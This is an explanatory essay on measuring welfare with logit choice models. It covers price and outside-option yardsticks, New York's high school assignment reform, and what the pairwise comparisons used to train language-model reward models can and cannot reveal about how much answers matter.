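All these calculations assume a particular relationship between utility and income. The logarithm is convenient, but a different function could give a different answer from the same data. *Empirical welfare analysis for discrete choice* (Bhattacharya, 2018) shows that this assumption isn't necessary for price changes. The result requires only that each option's utility rise continuously with the money a person has left, and it allows people to differ from one another in any way.

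In the simplest case, only the train fare changes. Suppose it rises from €4 to €7, and that among people with the same income, 60 percent take the train at €4, 50 percent at €5, 42 percent at €6 and 36 percent at €7. Anyone who would switch to the bus at €5 loses at most €1 from the fare rise, as measured by EV, because simply losing €1 would be at least as bad for them. Anyone who would still take the train at €5 loses more than €1. So 60 percent of people lose something, 50 percent lose more than €1, 42 percent lose more than €2, and 36 percent lose the full €3. The average loss is Dupuit's area under the demand curve between €4 and €7, or about €1.40. Here that area equals the average EV exactly, even with income effects.

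Estimating CV takes more data. To find the share of people who would need more than €1 in compensation, the analyst has to know how many would take the train at €5 if they were also €1 richer. The data must therefore include variation in income as well as in fares. But if richer people have different tastes for trains, comparing them with poorer people won't show how an extra euro would change either group's choices. Bhattacharya notes that in this situation EV can still be used for a price rise, but CV can't.

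When several prices change together, the analyst needs choice probabilities at particular combinations of prices and incomes. Handling one price at a time doesn't work, because after the first change people need different amounts of compensation, which the analyst can't observe. The ordinary area under the demand curves also depends on the order in which the prices change, so it isn't well defined. CV and EV still have definite values, and Bhattacharya gives formulas for their distributions.

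The method cannot always give an exact figure. If the railway makes the train faster instead of cheaper, the choice data generally give only a range for the benefit, because a fare reduces the money a passenger has left by a known amount, but ten minutes of travel time has no known equivalent in money. If the railway closes, the full distribution of losses depends on demand at fares so high that nobody would travel. Companies have no reason to charge such fares, so Bhattacharya can give only a lower bound. A standard logit model would produce an exact figure, but only by assuming the shape of the demand curve at fares no one has ever paid.

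Those assumptions can affect a policy conclusion. Bhattacharya applied the method to data on how people choose between ways of fishing, and estimated the effects of changing price and quality and of removing some options. The new estimates varied much less with income than logsum estimates from the same data, and in the opposite direction. An official relying on the logsum would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the changes fell more heavily on richer or poorer people.

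Every improvement on the logsum requires more data. The logsum measure needs one number about money, the effect of a euro on utility. A model with income effects needs people's incomes and enough variation in them to estimate how the value of a euro changes. Bhattacharya's method needs no formula for utility, but it needs the choices people make at every fare between the old fare and the new one and, for CV, at slightly different incomes too. It therefore can't be used on data in which the fare never varied.

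## Why does the calculation need a price or another yardstick?

An analyst can fit a logit model to choices in which the fare never varied, or in which nobody paid anything, and the model may predict well. A welfare calculation needs more information, because the analyst can't determine the unit of utility (its scale) or its zero point (its level) from choices alone. A price can set the scale, but the analyst needs something else to set the level, usually an option that the policy doesn't change.

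### The unit

Suppose we double everything in the commuter's decision. The bus and the train each had a calculated utility of −1, and now each has −2. A bad knee that took 0.3 off the train's utility now takes off 0.6. Whichever option had the higher total before still has it, so every commuter makes the same choice as before, and we couldn't distinguish the two versions with any amount of data on their choices.

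Analysts therefore have to choose the unit themselves, and they usually do it by fixing the size of the noise. Hensher and Greene, in *Nested Logit Specification*, call this a necessity, since without it the model has no single solution. Different models fix the noise at different sizes. The logit model's noise has a variance of about 1.6, and SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a software manual, points out that this makes its coefficients about 1.3 times as large as those of a model with a variance of 1. The commuters dislike fares just as much in both. What the analyst estimates is really a ratio:

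estimated coefficient = strength of the taste / size of the noise

A coefficient of 0.5 on each euro could mean that people strongly dislike paying but their choices also depend heavily on factors the analyst can't see, or that they mind paying only a little and those other factors matter little too.

The price coefficient contains the same arbitrary unit as the gain in utility, so dividing one by the other removes it. With noise of twice the usual size, the expected utility of the best option is, up to a constant,

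2 × ln Σ_j exp(V_j / 2)

In the doubled version, the railway's improvement raises the train's utility from −2 to −1, and this formula rises by 0.562 instead of the original 0.281. But a euro on the fare now lowers utility by 1 instead of 0.5, so the benefit is 0.562 / 1, which is still 56 cents a trip.

Comparing gains in utility without converting them can be badly misleading. Commuters in a second city might feel just as strongly about fares and the improvement, but have unseen reasons that are twice as strong. A model fitted to their choices would have coefficients half the size, so a euro and the improvement would each count for 0.25. The logsum would rise by 0.133, making it look as if these commuters gained less than half as much as those in the first city. In euros, they would gain 53 cents a trip, compared with 56 in the first city. The small remaining difference is real, because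 fewer people in the second city would switch to the better train when their other reasons for choosing the bus are stronger.

McFadden avoids the arbitrary unit by writing utility in money from the start:

U = income − price + value of other attributes + σ × noise

A euro is now worth 1 by definition, and the analyst estimates σ, the size of the noise in euros. For the original commuters σ is 2, which is equivalent to a price coefficient of 0.5.

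### The zero point

Suppose the city puts air conditioning on every bus and train, which adds 0.5 to the utility of both. Every commuter is better off by the equivalent of €1 a trip, but half still take the bus and half the train, so their choices don't reveal the improvement. Choices depend only on differences in utility, as Choice Modelling Academy's *Decision rules* (2025) shows by adding the same amount to every option. An analyst who had learned the value of air conditioning elsewhere, such as on a route where only some trains had it, could add it to the model by hand.

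The price coefficient doesn't help here, because dividing an unknown amount of utility by a coefficient of 0.5 gives an unknown number of euros. Comparing the logsum before and after the change doesn't help either, because the unknown zero point cancels only if it has stayed the same.

The improvement can show up in the share of people who choose an outside option. Suppose commuters can also cycle, and at first a third of them choose each option. After the air conditioning arrives, the share who cycle falls from 33 to 23 percent. If cycling itself hasn't changed, the bus and the train must each have gained 0.5 in utility. The logsum rises by 0.359, so the average benefit is 72 cents a trip.

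But the shares would change in exactly the same way if the bus and the train stayed the same and cycling became worse by 0.5, perhaps because the roads became more dangerous. The logsum would fall by 0.141, and commuters would lose 28 cents a trip on average. So the outside option has to be one that didn't change, and we can't confirm this from the choice data. McFadden's framework assumes that some options are always available and unaffected by the policy. These usually include buying nothing, which by convention has a price of zero.

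*New Products, Quality Changes, and Welfare Measures Computed from Estimated Demand Systems* (Nevo, 2003) examines American sales of breakfast cereal from 1988 to 1992. Prices rose a lot, but people went on buying about as much cereal. The cereal may have improved, in which case customers were getting something for the higher prices, or the other things they could have eaten may have become less attractive, in which case they were simply paying more. The data included a price for every brand, so the calculation had a scale. Even so, Nevo's price index, which takes account of quality, rose by 35 percent over the five years or fell by 2.4 percent, depending on the assumptions. Most of that range came from whether cereal or its alternatives were assumed to have changed.

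Analysts can also do without an outside option by assuming that the levels stay fixed. This is reasonable if a policy only changes who gets which of the existing options, as in the New York school reform described below.

### Minutes instead of euros

The unit can be travel time instead of money. If an extra minute of travel lowers the commuter's utility by 0.05, the gain of 0.281 is worth 0.281 / 0.05, or 5.6 minutes a trip. For 10,000 trips a day, that comes to about 940 hours a day. Doubling all the utilities would also double the effect of a minute, so the result would be the same.

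De Jong and colleagues list seven applications of the logsum to transport projects. Four converted it directly into money, and one, using the Dutch national model, converted it into minutes and then into euros. San Francisco's planners expressed it only in minutes spent inside a vehicle, following the rules of the US Federal Transit Administration, which funds new transit lines. The rules also limited them to benefits that show up in people's choice of how to travel, although their model could predict where and when people travel as well.

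Freedman, Castiglione and Charlton (2006), in *Analysis of New Starts Project by Using Tour-Based Model of San Francisco*, describe how San Francisco used its tour-based model to apply for federal money for the Central Subway, a new line downtown. They had to write software to convert the model's output to the format of the federal agency's program for adding up benefits to passengers. A fixed unit makes sense for an agency that receives applications from many cities, because each city's model has its own noise and raw logsums from different models aren't comparable.

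The study that used TIGRIS, another Dutch transport model, didn't convert the logsum at all. An unconverted logsum can still show whether a plan makes a group of travellers better or worse off, and which of two plans is better for them. It can't show whether the gain is large. Adding up gains is also risky if they come from separately estimated models, say one for commuting and one for shopping, because 0.1 may stand for a different amount in each. (A reward model's scores are in units of this kind too, since the usual comparisons of answers include no price.)

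### High schools in New York

Public schools charge no fees, so a study of how families choose between them has no price to use. In *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017) instead used miles of travel to measure how much students had gained when New York City changed how it allocated high school places.

Under the old system, students applied to up to five programs out of more than 600, and the schools made their offers without coordinating. Some students received several offers, while about half received none in the first round. In the end officials had to place 37 percent of students themselves, usually in a school close to home. In autumn 2003 the city introduced a system in which students ranked up to 12 programs and each student received at most one offer. It works like this:

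1. Every student applies to their first choice.
2. Each program provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone with a lower priority.
4. This continues until no rejected student has a program left to try.

In this procedure students can't lose a place at a lower choice by aiming high first, so they have little reason to misstate their preferences. The researchers therefore took the rankings at face value. (The limit of 12 could still have affected the fifth of students who used all 12 places.) They had 542,666 ranked choices by 69,907 students among 497 programs, and they fitted a random utility model of this form:

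utility of a program = value of its characteristics to the student − miles from home + noise

This is McFadden's equation with miles in place of euros. Each mile lowers utility by exactly 1, so the model measures everything else by the extra distance a student would be willing to travel. The estimates come from comparing similar students who live at different distances from the same program. If students who live further away are almost as likely to rank it, its other features must be worth many miles to them. In the simplest version of the model, 100 more students in the ninth grade put applicants off about as much as 0.16 more miles of travel.

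Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues compared the two systems with two extremes. In one, every student goes to the nearest school with room. In the other, a planner who knows everyone's utilities chooses the allocation with the highest average utility. For the old system, the table shows the most favourable estimate, which assumes that students chose the best possible applications.

| Allocation | Average utility, in miles above the nearest-school allocation |
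|---|---|
| Nearest school with room | 0 |
| Old system, with the best possible applications | 6.7 |
| New system | 15.2 |
| Highest possible average | 19.0 |

On these figures, the reform was worth 8.5 miles to the average student. If students listed their true favourites under the old system, it was worth 10.6 miles. The average distance to school rose by 0.69 miles, from 3.36 to 4.05, so someone who looked only at distance would have concluded that the reform made students worse off.

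The new system achieves 80 percent of the possible gain, and that percentage is the same in miles, kilometres or any other unit, as long as every student's gain is measured in the same one. But to weigh the better schools against the longer journeys, the researchers needed to know how much a mile of travel mattered relative to the quality of a school.

The number of miles also depends heavily on how we interpret the noise, which has a standard deviation of 7.9 miles in the main version of the model. If all 497 programs had the same measured characteristics and were equally far away, a student's favourite would still be about 24 miles better than the average program, because it had the largest of 497 random draws. A large part of the estimated benefit therefore comes from preferences that the model can't explain. That benefit is real if the students had good reasons for their rankings. Some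 evidence suggests that they did, or at least that they preferred the new allocation. The share of students who left the city's public schools after receiving their place fell from 8.5 to 6.4 percent, and the share who enrolled in a different public school fell from 18.6 to 11.4 percent. These declines support the conclusion that students gained, but they don't show whether the gain was 10 miles or two.

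The study doesn't include an outside option, such as a private school or a move to the suburbs. Researchers often assume that students would rather leave the system than attend a school they didn't rank. That seemed wrong here, because most students who submitted a short list and got no place applied in a later round, and were likely to accept what they got. The researchers instead held the schools' characteristics fixed and looked only at which students went where, so their method can't show whether New York's schools were getting better or worse overall.

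### What a yardstick has to do

People must be willing to trade the yardstick against other things they care about. If employers pay for everyone's travel, fares will have almost no effect on commuters' choices, so the fare coefficient will be close to zero and dividing by it will give an implausibly large benefit. With a price coefficient of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same rise in the logsum would be worth €5.62 a trip instead of 56 cents. Even when people care about the yardstick, a poorly estimated coefficient makes the welfare figure unreliable, however well the model predicts choices.

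The yardstick also has to differ between options. If the bus and the train both cost €2, the fare cancels out of the comparison just as the air conditioning did. And the differences must not be correlated with attractions that the analyst can't see. If more expensive trains have better seats that the analyst doesn't know about, people will seem to mind high fares less than they do. The price coefficient will be too small and the benefit in euros too large. In New York, the equivalent assumption is that students who live near a program don't have an unexplained liking for it. This would be false if families had moved to be near schools they liked, in which case Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues expect their estimates to understate the value of a place nearby.

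Finally, one unit of the yardstick has to be worth the same throughout the calculation. The value of a euro can change when a policy makes people much richer or poorer, and the value of a minute can change too. For example, if the railway adds carriages so that everyone gets a seat, a minute on the train becomes less unpleasant, so the same gain in utility equals more minutes than before.

Miles have a similar problem in the New York study, because the model treats the nineteenth mile as being as bad as the first. Students' first choices were 4.4 miles from home on average, so 19 miles is much farther than most of the journeys they were considering. A long trip across the city might be much worse than the model implies, in which case the true benefit would equal fewer miles. The model also assumes that every student minds a mile equally. If one student minds travel half as much as another,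 perhaps because of a direct subway line, an equally strong preference for a school should count as twice as many miles for that student. The 19 miles therefore give a rough idea of how much is at stake, and the ranking of the systems is more reliable than the estimated differences between them.

### What is lost without money

A new subway line costs money, so an estimate of its benefits in minutes can't show whether it is worth building. An agency with a fixed budget can still use such estimates to fund the projects that save the most minutes per dollar. To decide how large the budget should be, someone has to put a price on a minute. If that price comes from a different study, it may be inconsistent with the model used to estimate the minutes, as it was in some of the estimates for Rondje Randstad.

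Compensation also becomes difficult when welfare is measured in miles. A government can pay someone a compensating variation in euros, but nobody can give ten miles to a student who ended up at a worse school. The city could offer a shorter journey or a free bus, but only within limits, and it would need to know how much the student valued them.

Choosing a different unit can change which of two projects looks better. Suppose one project gives well-paid commuters a benefit they value as much as saving 10 minutes, and another gives the same number of low-paid commuters a benefit they value as much as saving 15 minutes. If the first group would pay 30 cents to save a minute and the second group 10 cents, the benefits are worth €3 and €1.50 per person. The second project is better when measured in minutes, but the first is better in euros. Both calculations are based on the same choices, which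 don't determine whether a minute or a euro should count equally for everyone.

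## What do the comparisons behind a reward model leave unmeasured?

A reward model learns from simpler data than studies of commuters or schools use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical record as a prompt, the answer a person preferred and the answer they rejected. Some datasets add ratings, rankings of several answers or written criticism, but plain pairs remain common because they are simple and fit models of choice well. The person pays nothing for the better answer, so the record contains no price, and it has no substitute for one, such as travel time or distance. The person also can't choose to have no answer, so the record has no outside option. If both answers would leave a user worse off than no answer, the label still shows only which one the person preferred.

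The same comparison also rarely appears twice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, where people compared 130 whole language models more than 1.7 million times, so each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In typical data for a reward model, each answer appears in only one comparison, so a thousand answers yield 500 labels. The reward model has to score an answer largely by generalising from similar ones.

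### A separate zero for every prompt

Without an outside option, the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary, and it can be different for every prompt. Take two prompts, one asking for a birthday message to a colleague and the other asking whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Answers A and B are birthday messages, and answers C and D are medical advice. These two sets of scores (invented for the example) fit people's choices equally well:

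| Answer | Original scores | Shifted scores | Predicted share preferring it to the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (message) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 65% |
| B (message) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 35% |
| C (medical) | 1.0 | 6.0 | 90% |
| D (medical) | −1.2 | 3.8 | 10% |

The shifted scores add 5 to both medical answers. The gap between C and D is still 2.2, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same probability and the same training penalty. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that this holds for any constant, even if each prompt has a different one. A developer looking at the original scores might conclude that the language model is better at birthday messages than at medical advice, but might conclude the opposite from the shifted scores. No number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt could show which conclusion is right.

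Rawat gives an example based on Rust's problem of when to replace an engine. Keeping the engine has a reward of 1 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it has a reward of −0.5 in both cases. Rawat recovers the rewards with the DPO formula, leaving out the term that depends only on the prompt (here, the mileage). Keeping the engine now scores 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage. The gaps between keeping and replacing are still correct, at 1.5 and 0.7, but keeping a high-mileage engine now scores higher than keeping a low-mileage one.

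A real reward model does produce a zero point for each prompt, because a single network scores the answers to every prompt. But nothing in the training data corrects these zero points when they are wrong. *WildReward* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks don't check them either, since they mostly test whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly. The paper instead tests how often a good answer from one conversation outscores a bad answer from another, and finds that conventional reward models often do poorly.

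### Two language models, the same prompts

The constants are harmless when a developer compares two language models on the same prompts. If model 1 answers with A and D, and model 2 with B and C, their averages are 0.4 and 1.2 on the original scores, and 2.9 and 3.7 on the shifted scores. Model 2 leads by 0.8 either way, because the same constant goes into both averages. Similarly, the constants are harmless in RLHF, because adding 5 to the score of every possible answer to a prompt doesn't favour one answer over another.

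*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows that two sets of rewards rank all possible language models in the same order if and only if we can turn one set into the other by multiplying every reward by the same positive number and then adding a constant, which can differ between prompts. The multiplier must be the same for every prompt because changing it for one prompt would change how much an improvement on that prompt counts against an improvement on another.

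The constants no longer cancel if the mix of prompts changes. If people like model 2's medical advice, they may ask it more medical questions, raising these from half to three-quarters of all prompts. The average reward then falls from 1.2 to 1.1 on the original scores, but rises from 3.7 to 4.85 on the shifted ones. Neither change shows whether people are better off. Transport economists face the same problem when a faster train leads people to make new trips, but they can compare a new trip with staying at home.

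### Why labels can't always identify the best model

Even with the same prompts, the developer has to decide how much each improvement matters. Ordinal labels don't include this information, because they show only which answer is better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using these labels alone can guarantee finding the developer's most preferred language model for every set of preferences the developer might have. The result applies to both RLHF and DPO, and to any number of labels.

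The proof needs only two language models that differ on two prompts:

1. Model 1 writes the better birthday message, and model 2 gives the better medical advice.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about both prompts: A is better than B, and C is better than D. One gains 1 from the better message and 3 from the better advice, and so prefers model 2. The other gains 3 from the message and 1 from the advice, and so prefers model 1.
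3. If each developer labels the answers, they produce identical data.
4. A method that sees only these data must select the same language model for both developers, so it selects the wrong one for one of them.

The two developers are alternative possibilities for one person's preferences, so the problem doesn't depend on people disagreeing with one another. Even a million more labels on the same answers couldn't show which possibility is true, because the labels would look the same either way.

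Ordinal labels can still succeed in ordinary cases, although the theorem shows that success isn't guaranteed. If one language model gives the better answer to every prompt, ordinal labels are enough to identify it. A developer might also guess correctly that medical advice matters more than birthday messages, but the labels don't contain that information. Trade-offs between prompts do occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 prompts through a DPO training run, the average training penalty improved, but the penalty on 27 percent of the prompts was worse than at the start.

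In practice, RLHF makes these trade-offs by averaging rewards across prompts. In the table, model 2 gains 2.2 on the medical advice and loses 0.6 on the birthday message, so its average reward is higher. Averaging weights each improvement by the size of its reward gap, which is reasonable only if the gaps reflect how much the improvements matter.

### Do choice frequencies reveal importance?

A good reply to the theorem is that it assumes every label records the true ranking, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model people sometimes choose the answer with the lower utility, and do so less often when the gap is larger. The two developers would then produce different data. The one who gains 1 from the better message and 3 from the better advice would choose the better message 73 percent of the time and the better advice 95 percent. The other developer's percentages would be reversed. With enough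 repeated choices, we could tell them apart and select the right language model for each.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use this reasoning to explain how standard reward models can learn something about strength of preference. In their simulations, they knew the true utilities, so they could measure how closely the estimated utility gaps correlated with the true ones. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on 50 comparisons reached a correlation of about 0.5, where 0 means it learned nothing about strength and 1 is perfect.

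Choice frequencies can't be the whole explanation, though. The correlation was 0.53 even when the simulated person always chose the better option, so how often an option won a given comparison didn't depend on the size of the gap in utility. The network must have learned about strength of preference by generalising. It gives similar items similar scores, which worked well in these simulations because utility was a fairly smooth function of an item's attributes. The benefit of an answer may not vary so smoothly with its text, since changing one digit in a dose can make good advice dangerous.

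With real data, reward gaps depend even more on the network. As Whitfill and Slocum note, such data typically contain one comparison for each pair of answers, and a frequency can't be estimated from one choice. If a person chose C over D once, a reward gap of 1 gives a training penalty of 0.31, a gap of 5 gives 0.007, and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005. Because the penalty keeps falling, training on this comparison alone would widen the gap without limit. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the network's tendency to treat similar answers alike usually prevents this. The frequency behind a reward gap is therefore roughly the share of choices that went the same way among comparisons the network treats as similar. These comparisons generally involve different texts and often different people.

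Even with thousands of labels for every pair, a typo can still seem to matter more than a hidden medical danger. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the problem remains when nearly everyone spots the danger. If 99 percent of people prefer an answer to a copy with a spelling error, and 99 percent prefer accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice, the gap in reward is 4.6 in both cases, so correcting the spelling counts for as much as removing the danger.

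With enough data the two cases might separate, say into 99 percent for the spelling and 99.99 percent for the advice, but the gaps would then be 4.6 and 9.2, making the advice only twice as important. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the theorem with a medical error worth 100 and smaller improvements worth 0.2 each, a ratio of 500 to 1. To match this ratio, the gap for the advice would have to be 2,300, which would require a frequency no dataset could show. Ordinary slips set a much lower limit. If people click the wrong button once in 200 comparisons, no answer can win more than 99.5 percent of the time, and no gap can exceed 5.3.

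The spelling case goes wrong for the same reason as the red and blue buses. The two answers differ by only one word, so almost anything else a person likes or dislikes about one applies equally to the other. The noise nearly cancels, and a tiny difference in utility decides almost every choice. If the difference in noise is a tenth of its usual size, a utility gap of 0.46 produces a 99 percent majority, and the Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap as 4.6. A choice frequency shows how large a utility difference is relative to the noise in that comparison, so it can measure importance only if the noise is equally large in every comparison.

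Kaufmann and colleagues try to improve on frequencies by also using the time people take to choose, since quick choices often indicate strong preferences. Some people are faster than others, so the method compares times only within groups, such as the choices of a single person. In simulations based on a standard psychological model of decisions, this raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.56. The method may not help with the spelling error, because people can spot an obvious mistake quickly even when it matters little.

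### If the noise has a different shape

The step from a frequency to a gap also depends on the shape of the noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' noise terms follows a logistic distribution, but it could instead follow a normal distribution or a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are far more common. This table shows the gap each one implies:

| Share choosing the better answer | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
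|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 31.8 |
| Larger gap divided by smaller | 7.4 | 6.0 | 62 |

The units differ between columns, so only the ratios in the last row are comparable. These ratios can change which language model looks best. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to one prompt, where 99 percent of people prefer it, and model 2 gives the better answer to seven prompts, where 65 percent prefer it each time. Model 1 has the higher total with logistic noise, 4.60 to 4.33, but model 2 has the higher total with normal noise, 2.70 to 2.33.

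Whitfill and Slocum think the Bradley–Terry model's assumption of logistic noise is wrong. When they asked people what improvements were worth in money, the stated values clustered more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, with fewer extreme values. This is weak evidence about the noise. The values vary between pairs of answers partly because some improvements are bigger than others, and the model doesn't require those real differences to follow a logistic distribution.

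Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, avoids choosing a distribution for the noise in people's choices. The idea comes from econometrics, where researchers have long estimated choice models with unknown noise. In the simplest version, each candidate language model implies a reward gap between any two answers, much as in DPO. For each candidate, the method finds the rising curve that best predicts people's choices from those gaps. It then selects the candidate that, with its curve, makes the observed choices most likely. DPO does the same but always uses the logistic curve.

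Choices can reveal the spacing of rewards even when the noise distribution is unknown, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time, then A should beat C 98.8 percent of the time under logistic noise, 99.5 percent under normal noise, and 94.9 percent under Cauchy noise. Comparisons among three or more answers to the same prompt can therefore help distinguish these noise distributions, but records with only two answers to each prompt don't include such chains of comparisons.

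Kallus aims to find the language model with the highest average reward within a fixed limit on how far it may drift from the starting model. This only requires knowing the rewards up to one overall multiplier and a constant for each prompt, the same freedom that Whitfill and Slocum found. Kallus therefore doesn't try to recover the true rewards, which generally can't be identified in this setting. Under Kallus's conditions, which include sufficiently varied comparisons, noisy choices can identify the best language model even when nobody knows the shape of the noise. But the noise must have the same distribution for every prompt and every pair of answers, and the spelling error shows how easily that condition can fail.

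### If the noise is larger for some prompts

People's tastes in birthday messages probably vary more than their views on whether a medical answer is correct. Suppose model 1 writes a birthday message worth 1.5 more than model 2's, model 2 gives medical advice worth 1 more than model 1's, and the noise in people's choices is twice as large for the messages. Model 1 is then better overall. But 68 percent of people choose its message, while 73 percent choose model 2's advice. A reward model fitted on the assumption of equal noise therefore estimates gaps of 0.75 and 1, and ranks model 2 higher.

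More comparisons within each prompt wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a model with equal noise and gaps of 0.75 and 1 predicts exactly the same choices. Dividing by a price coefficient solved this problem for commuters in two cities, but a reward model has no price coefficient for either prompt.

Rescaling each prompt's rewards by their spread doesn't make them comparable across prompts. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment with 512 prompts that asked for the rest of a sentence beginning "Thank you for your", followed by a word such as "bid". Although the prompts were so similar, a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 scored their answers on different scales, so the researchers subtracted each prompt's average reward and divided by its standard deviation. This suited their purpose of training a network to predict the score of partly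 generated text. But it would be a mistake to use the rescaled rewards to weigh prompts against each other, because a prompt whose answers are all about equally good gets the same spread as one where some answers are dangerous.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

We could connect the prompts by asking people to compare a birthday message with a piece of medical advice. On the original scores, A has 2.0 and C has 1.0, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73 percent of people will prefer A. On the shifted scores, C has 6.0, and the prediction falls to 2 percent. Repeated comparisons between A and C could therefore show which set of scores is right. Conversely, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, nothing in it supports a comparison between a poem and a program.

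*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* recommends comparing answers to different prompts for a different reason. Two answers from the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so a person's choice between them is close to random. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to recognise. The paper proves that cross-prompt labels are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt labels, provided that the quality of answers to each prompt follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and that accuracy rises with the gap in quality at a decreasing rate.

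The paper's experiments support this. The researchers trained reward models on 40,000 labels and used each one to pick the best of 500 answers to new prompts. Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels picked better answers than those trained on same-prompt labels. The advantage was greatest when the same-prompt labels compared two answers of middling quality, and smaller when they compared the best of ten answers with the worst.

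No people took part in these experiments, however. The labels came from an existing reward model, with some random errors added. A reward model gives a number to every answer to every prompt, so it can compare a birthday message with medical advice as easily as two birthday messages. The experiments therefore show that cross-prompt labels are useful if someone can supply them, but not that people can make these comparisons meaningfully.

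It isn't obvious what question a person should answer when comparing responses to different prompts. If they judge how well each text responds to its own prompt, a perfect birthday message beats adequate medical advice, even if the advice does far more good. If they consider which situation they would rather be in, they may prefer needing a birthday message to having a medical problem, whatever the responses are like. We could find the difference between the two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof by asking whether they would rather have the better message with the worse advice, or the worse message with the better advice. Their answers would compare two improvements, which a comparison of A with C doesn't do.

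*WildReward* instead learns from users' reactions in real conversations and places them all on one ordered scale. In the paper's tests, this made scores more comparable between conversations. But the approach has a similar limitation, because users may be equally satisfied with a birthday message and medical advice that prevents a serious illness.

### What a structural interpretation would have to supply

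Rawat argues that preference optimization isn't welfare analysis because the scale and zero points are arbitrary and because comparisons cover only some kinds of answers. Researchers can narrow down the rewards that fit the data by observing choices in several environments, or by assuming that certain changes don't affect the reward. The assumptions give an estimate its structural interpretation, but the choices alone can't confirm them.

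In the commuter's case, the main assumption is that a euro on the fare lowers utility by as much as a euro off income. The corresponding assumption for a reward model, that one unit of reward represents the same benefit on every prompt, is much harder to defend. People have to give up other things to pay a fare, but in the standard comparison they never have to weigh a better birthday message against safer medical advice.

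RLHF can work well even if this assumption is false. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that to pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to put them in the right order. The paper tests simple classifiers that learn to predict whether each answer won or lost, without modelling the gap between the two answers compared. They generally picked better answers than Bradley–Terry reward models did, except when very few labels were wrong. So a reward model's success at improving answers is little evidence that the gaps between its scores measure benefits.

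The comparisons also cover a limited range of answers. In Zhao's example, a person compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the cautious one, which explains what is uncertain, to a shorter one that omits an important warning. The label doesn't show how much they valued caution compared with brevity, or which of two longer answers they would have chosen. RLHF may then lead the language model to write answers much longer and more cautious than any in the data, with rewards that depend on how the reward model happened to fit the original choice. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this, and Kallus shows that coverage is not a concern if the answers people compared came from that same starting model. Otherwise, the highest rewards may go to answers unlike any that people have compared.

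## The logsum also appears inside language-model training. Does it measure welfare there?

In RLHF, a developer tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For any prompt, the highest value this quantity can reach is a logsum, with almost the same formula economists use for the expected utility of the best option. But this logsum includes the penalty, whose size the developer chooses and which users don't bear. So even if the rewards perfectly measured how much each answer helps, the logsum wouldn't measure the value to a user of getting an answer to that prompt.

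### The best score that training can reach

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. The developer wants to maximise

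Σ_y p(y) × [r(y) − β ln(p(y) / p₀(y))]

We can find the maximum in three steps:

1. Multiply each starting probability by exp(r(y) / β) and add up the results. Call the total Z.
2. Divide each product by Z, which gives a new set of probabilities, p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z. Rearranging this gives r(y) = β ln(p\*(y) / p₀(y)) + β ln Z.
3. Substitute this expression for r(y) into the objective. The starting probabilities cancel, leaving β ln Z − β × (divergence of p from p\*).

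A divergence can't be negative, so the developer does best by making p equal to p\*. The highest possible value is then

β ln Z = β ln Σ_y p₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that practical training algorithms only approximate this objective, so a real training run may fall short of β ln Z.

For comparison, an economist's logsum with noise of size σ is σ ln Σ_j exp(V_j / σ). The terms correspond as follows:

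| Economist's logsum | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| Calculated utility of an option, V_j | Reward for an answer, r(y) |
| Size of the noise in people's choices, σ | Weight on the penalty, β |
| Every option counts once | Every answer counts in proportion to p₀(y) |
| Share of people choosing the option | Trained model's probability of giving the answer |

β ln Z differs in form from the ordinary logsum only in its weights. If the starting model gives N answers with equal probability, β ln Z is the ordinary logsum minus β ln N. The weights avoid the red-bus/blue-bus problem. If we split one answer into two wordings, each with half the original probability and the same reward, β ln Z stays the same.

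### Two explanations for the same choices

A noise term and a penalty lead to the same formula because two models of choice are known to be equivalent. In one, people choose the option with the highest sum of utility and Gumbel noise. In the other, there is no noise, but the chooser gets a bonus for unpredictability equal to the entropy of the choice probabilities, −Σ P ln P. This is zero for someone who always chooses the same option and 0.693 for someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between two. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that maximising average utility plus entropy also gives logit probabilities, and that the maximum is ln Σ exp(V).

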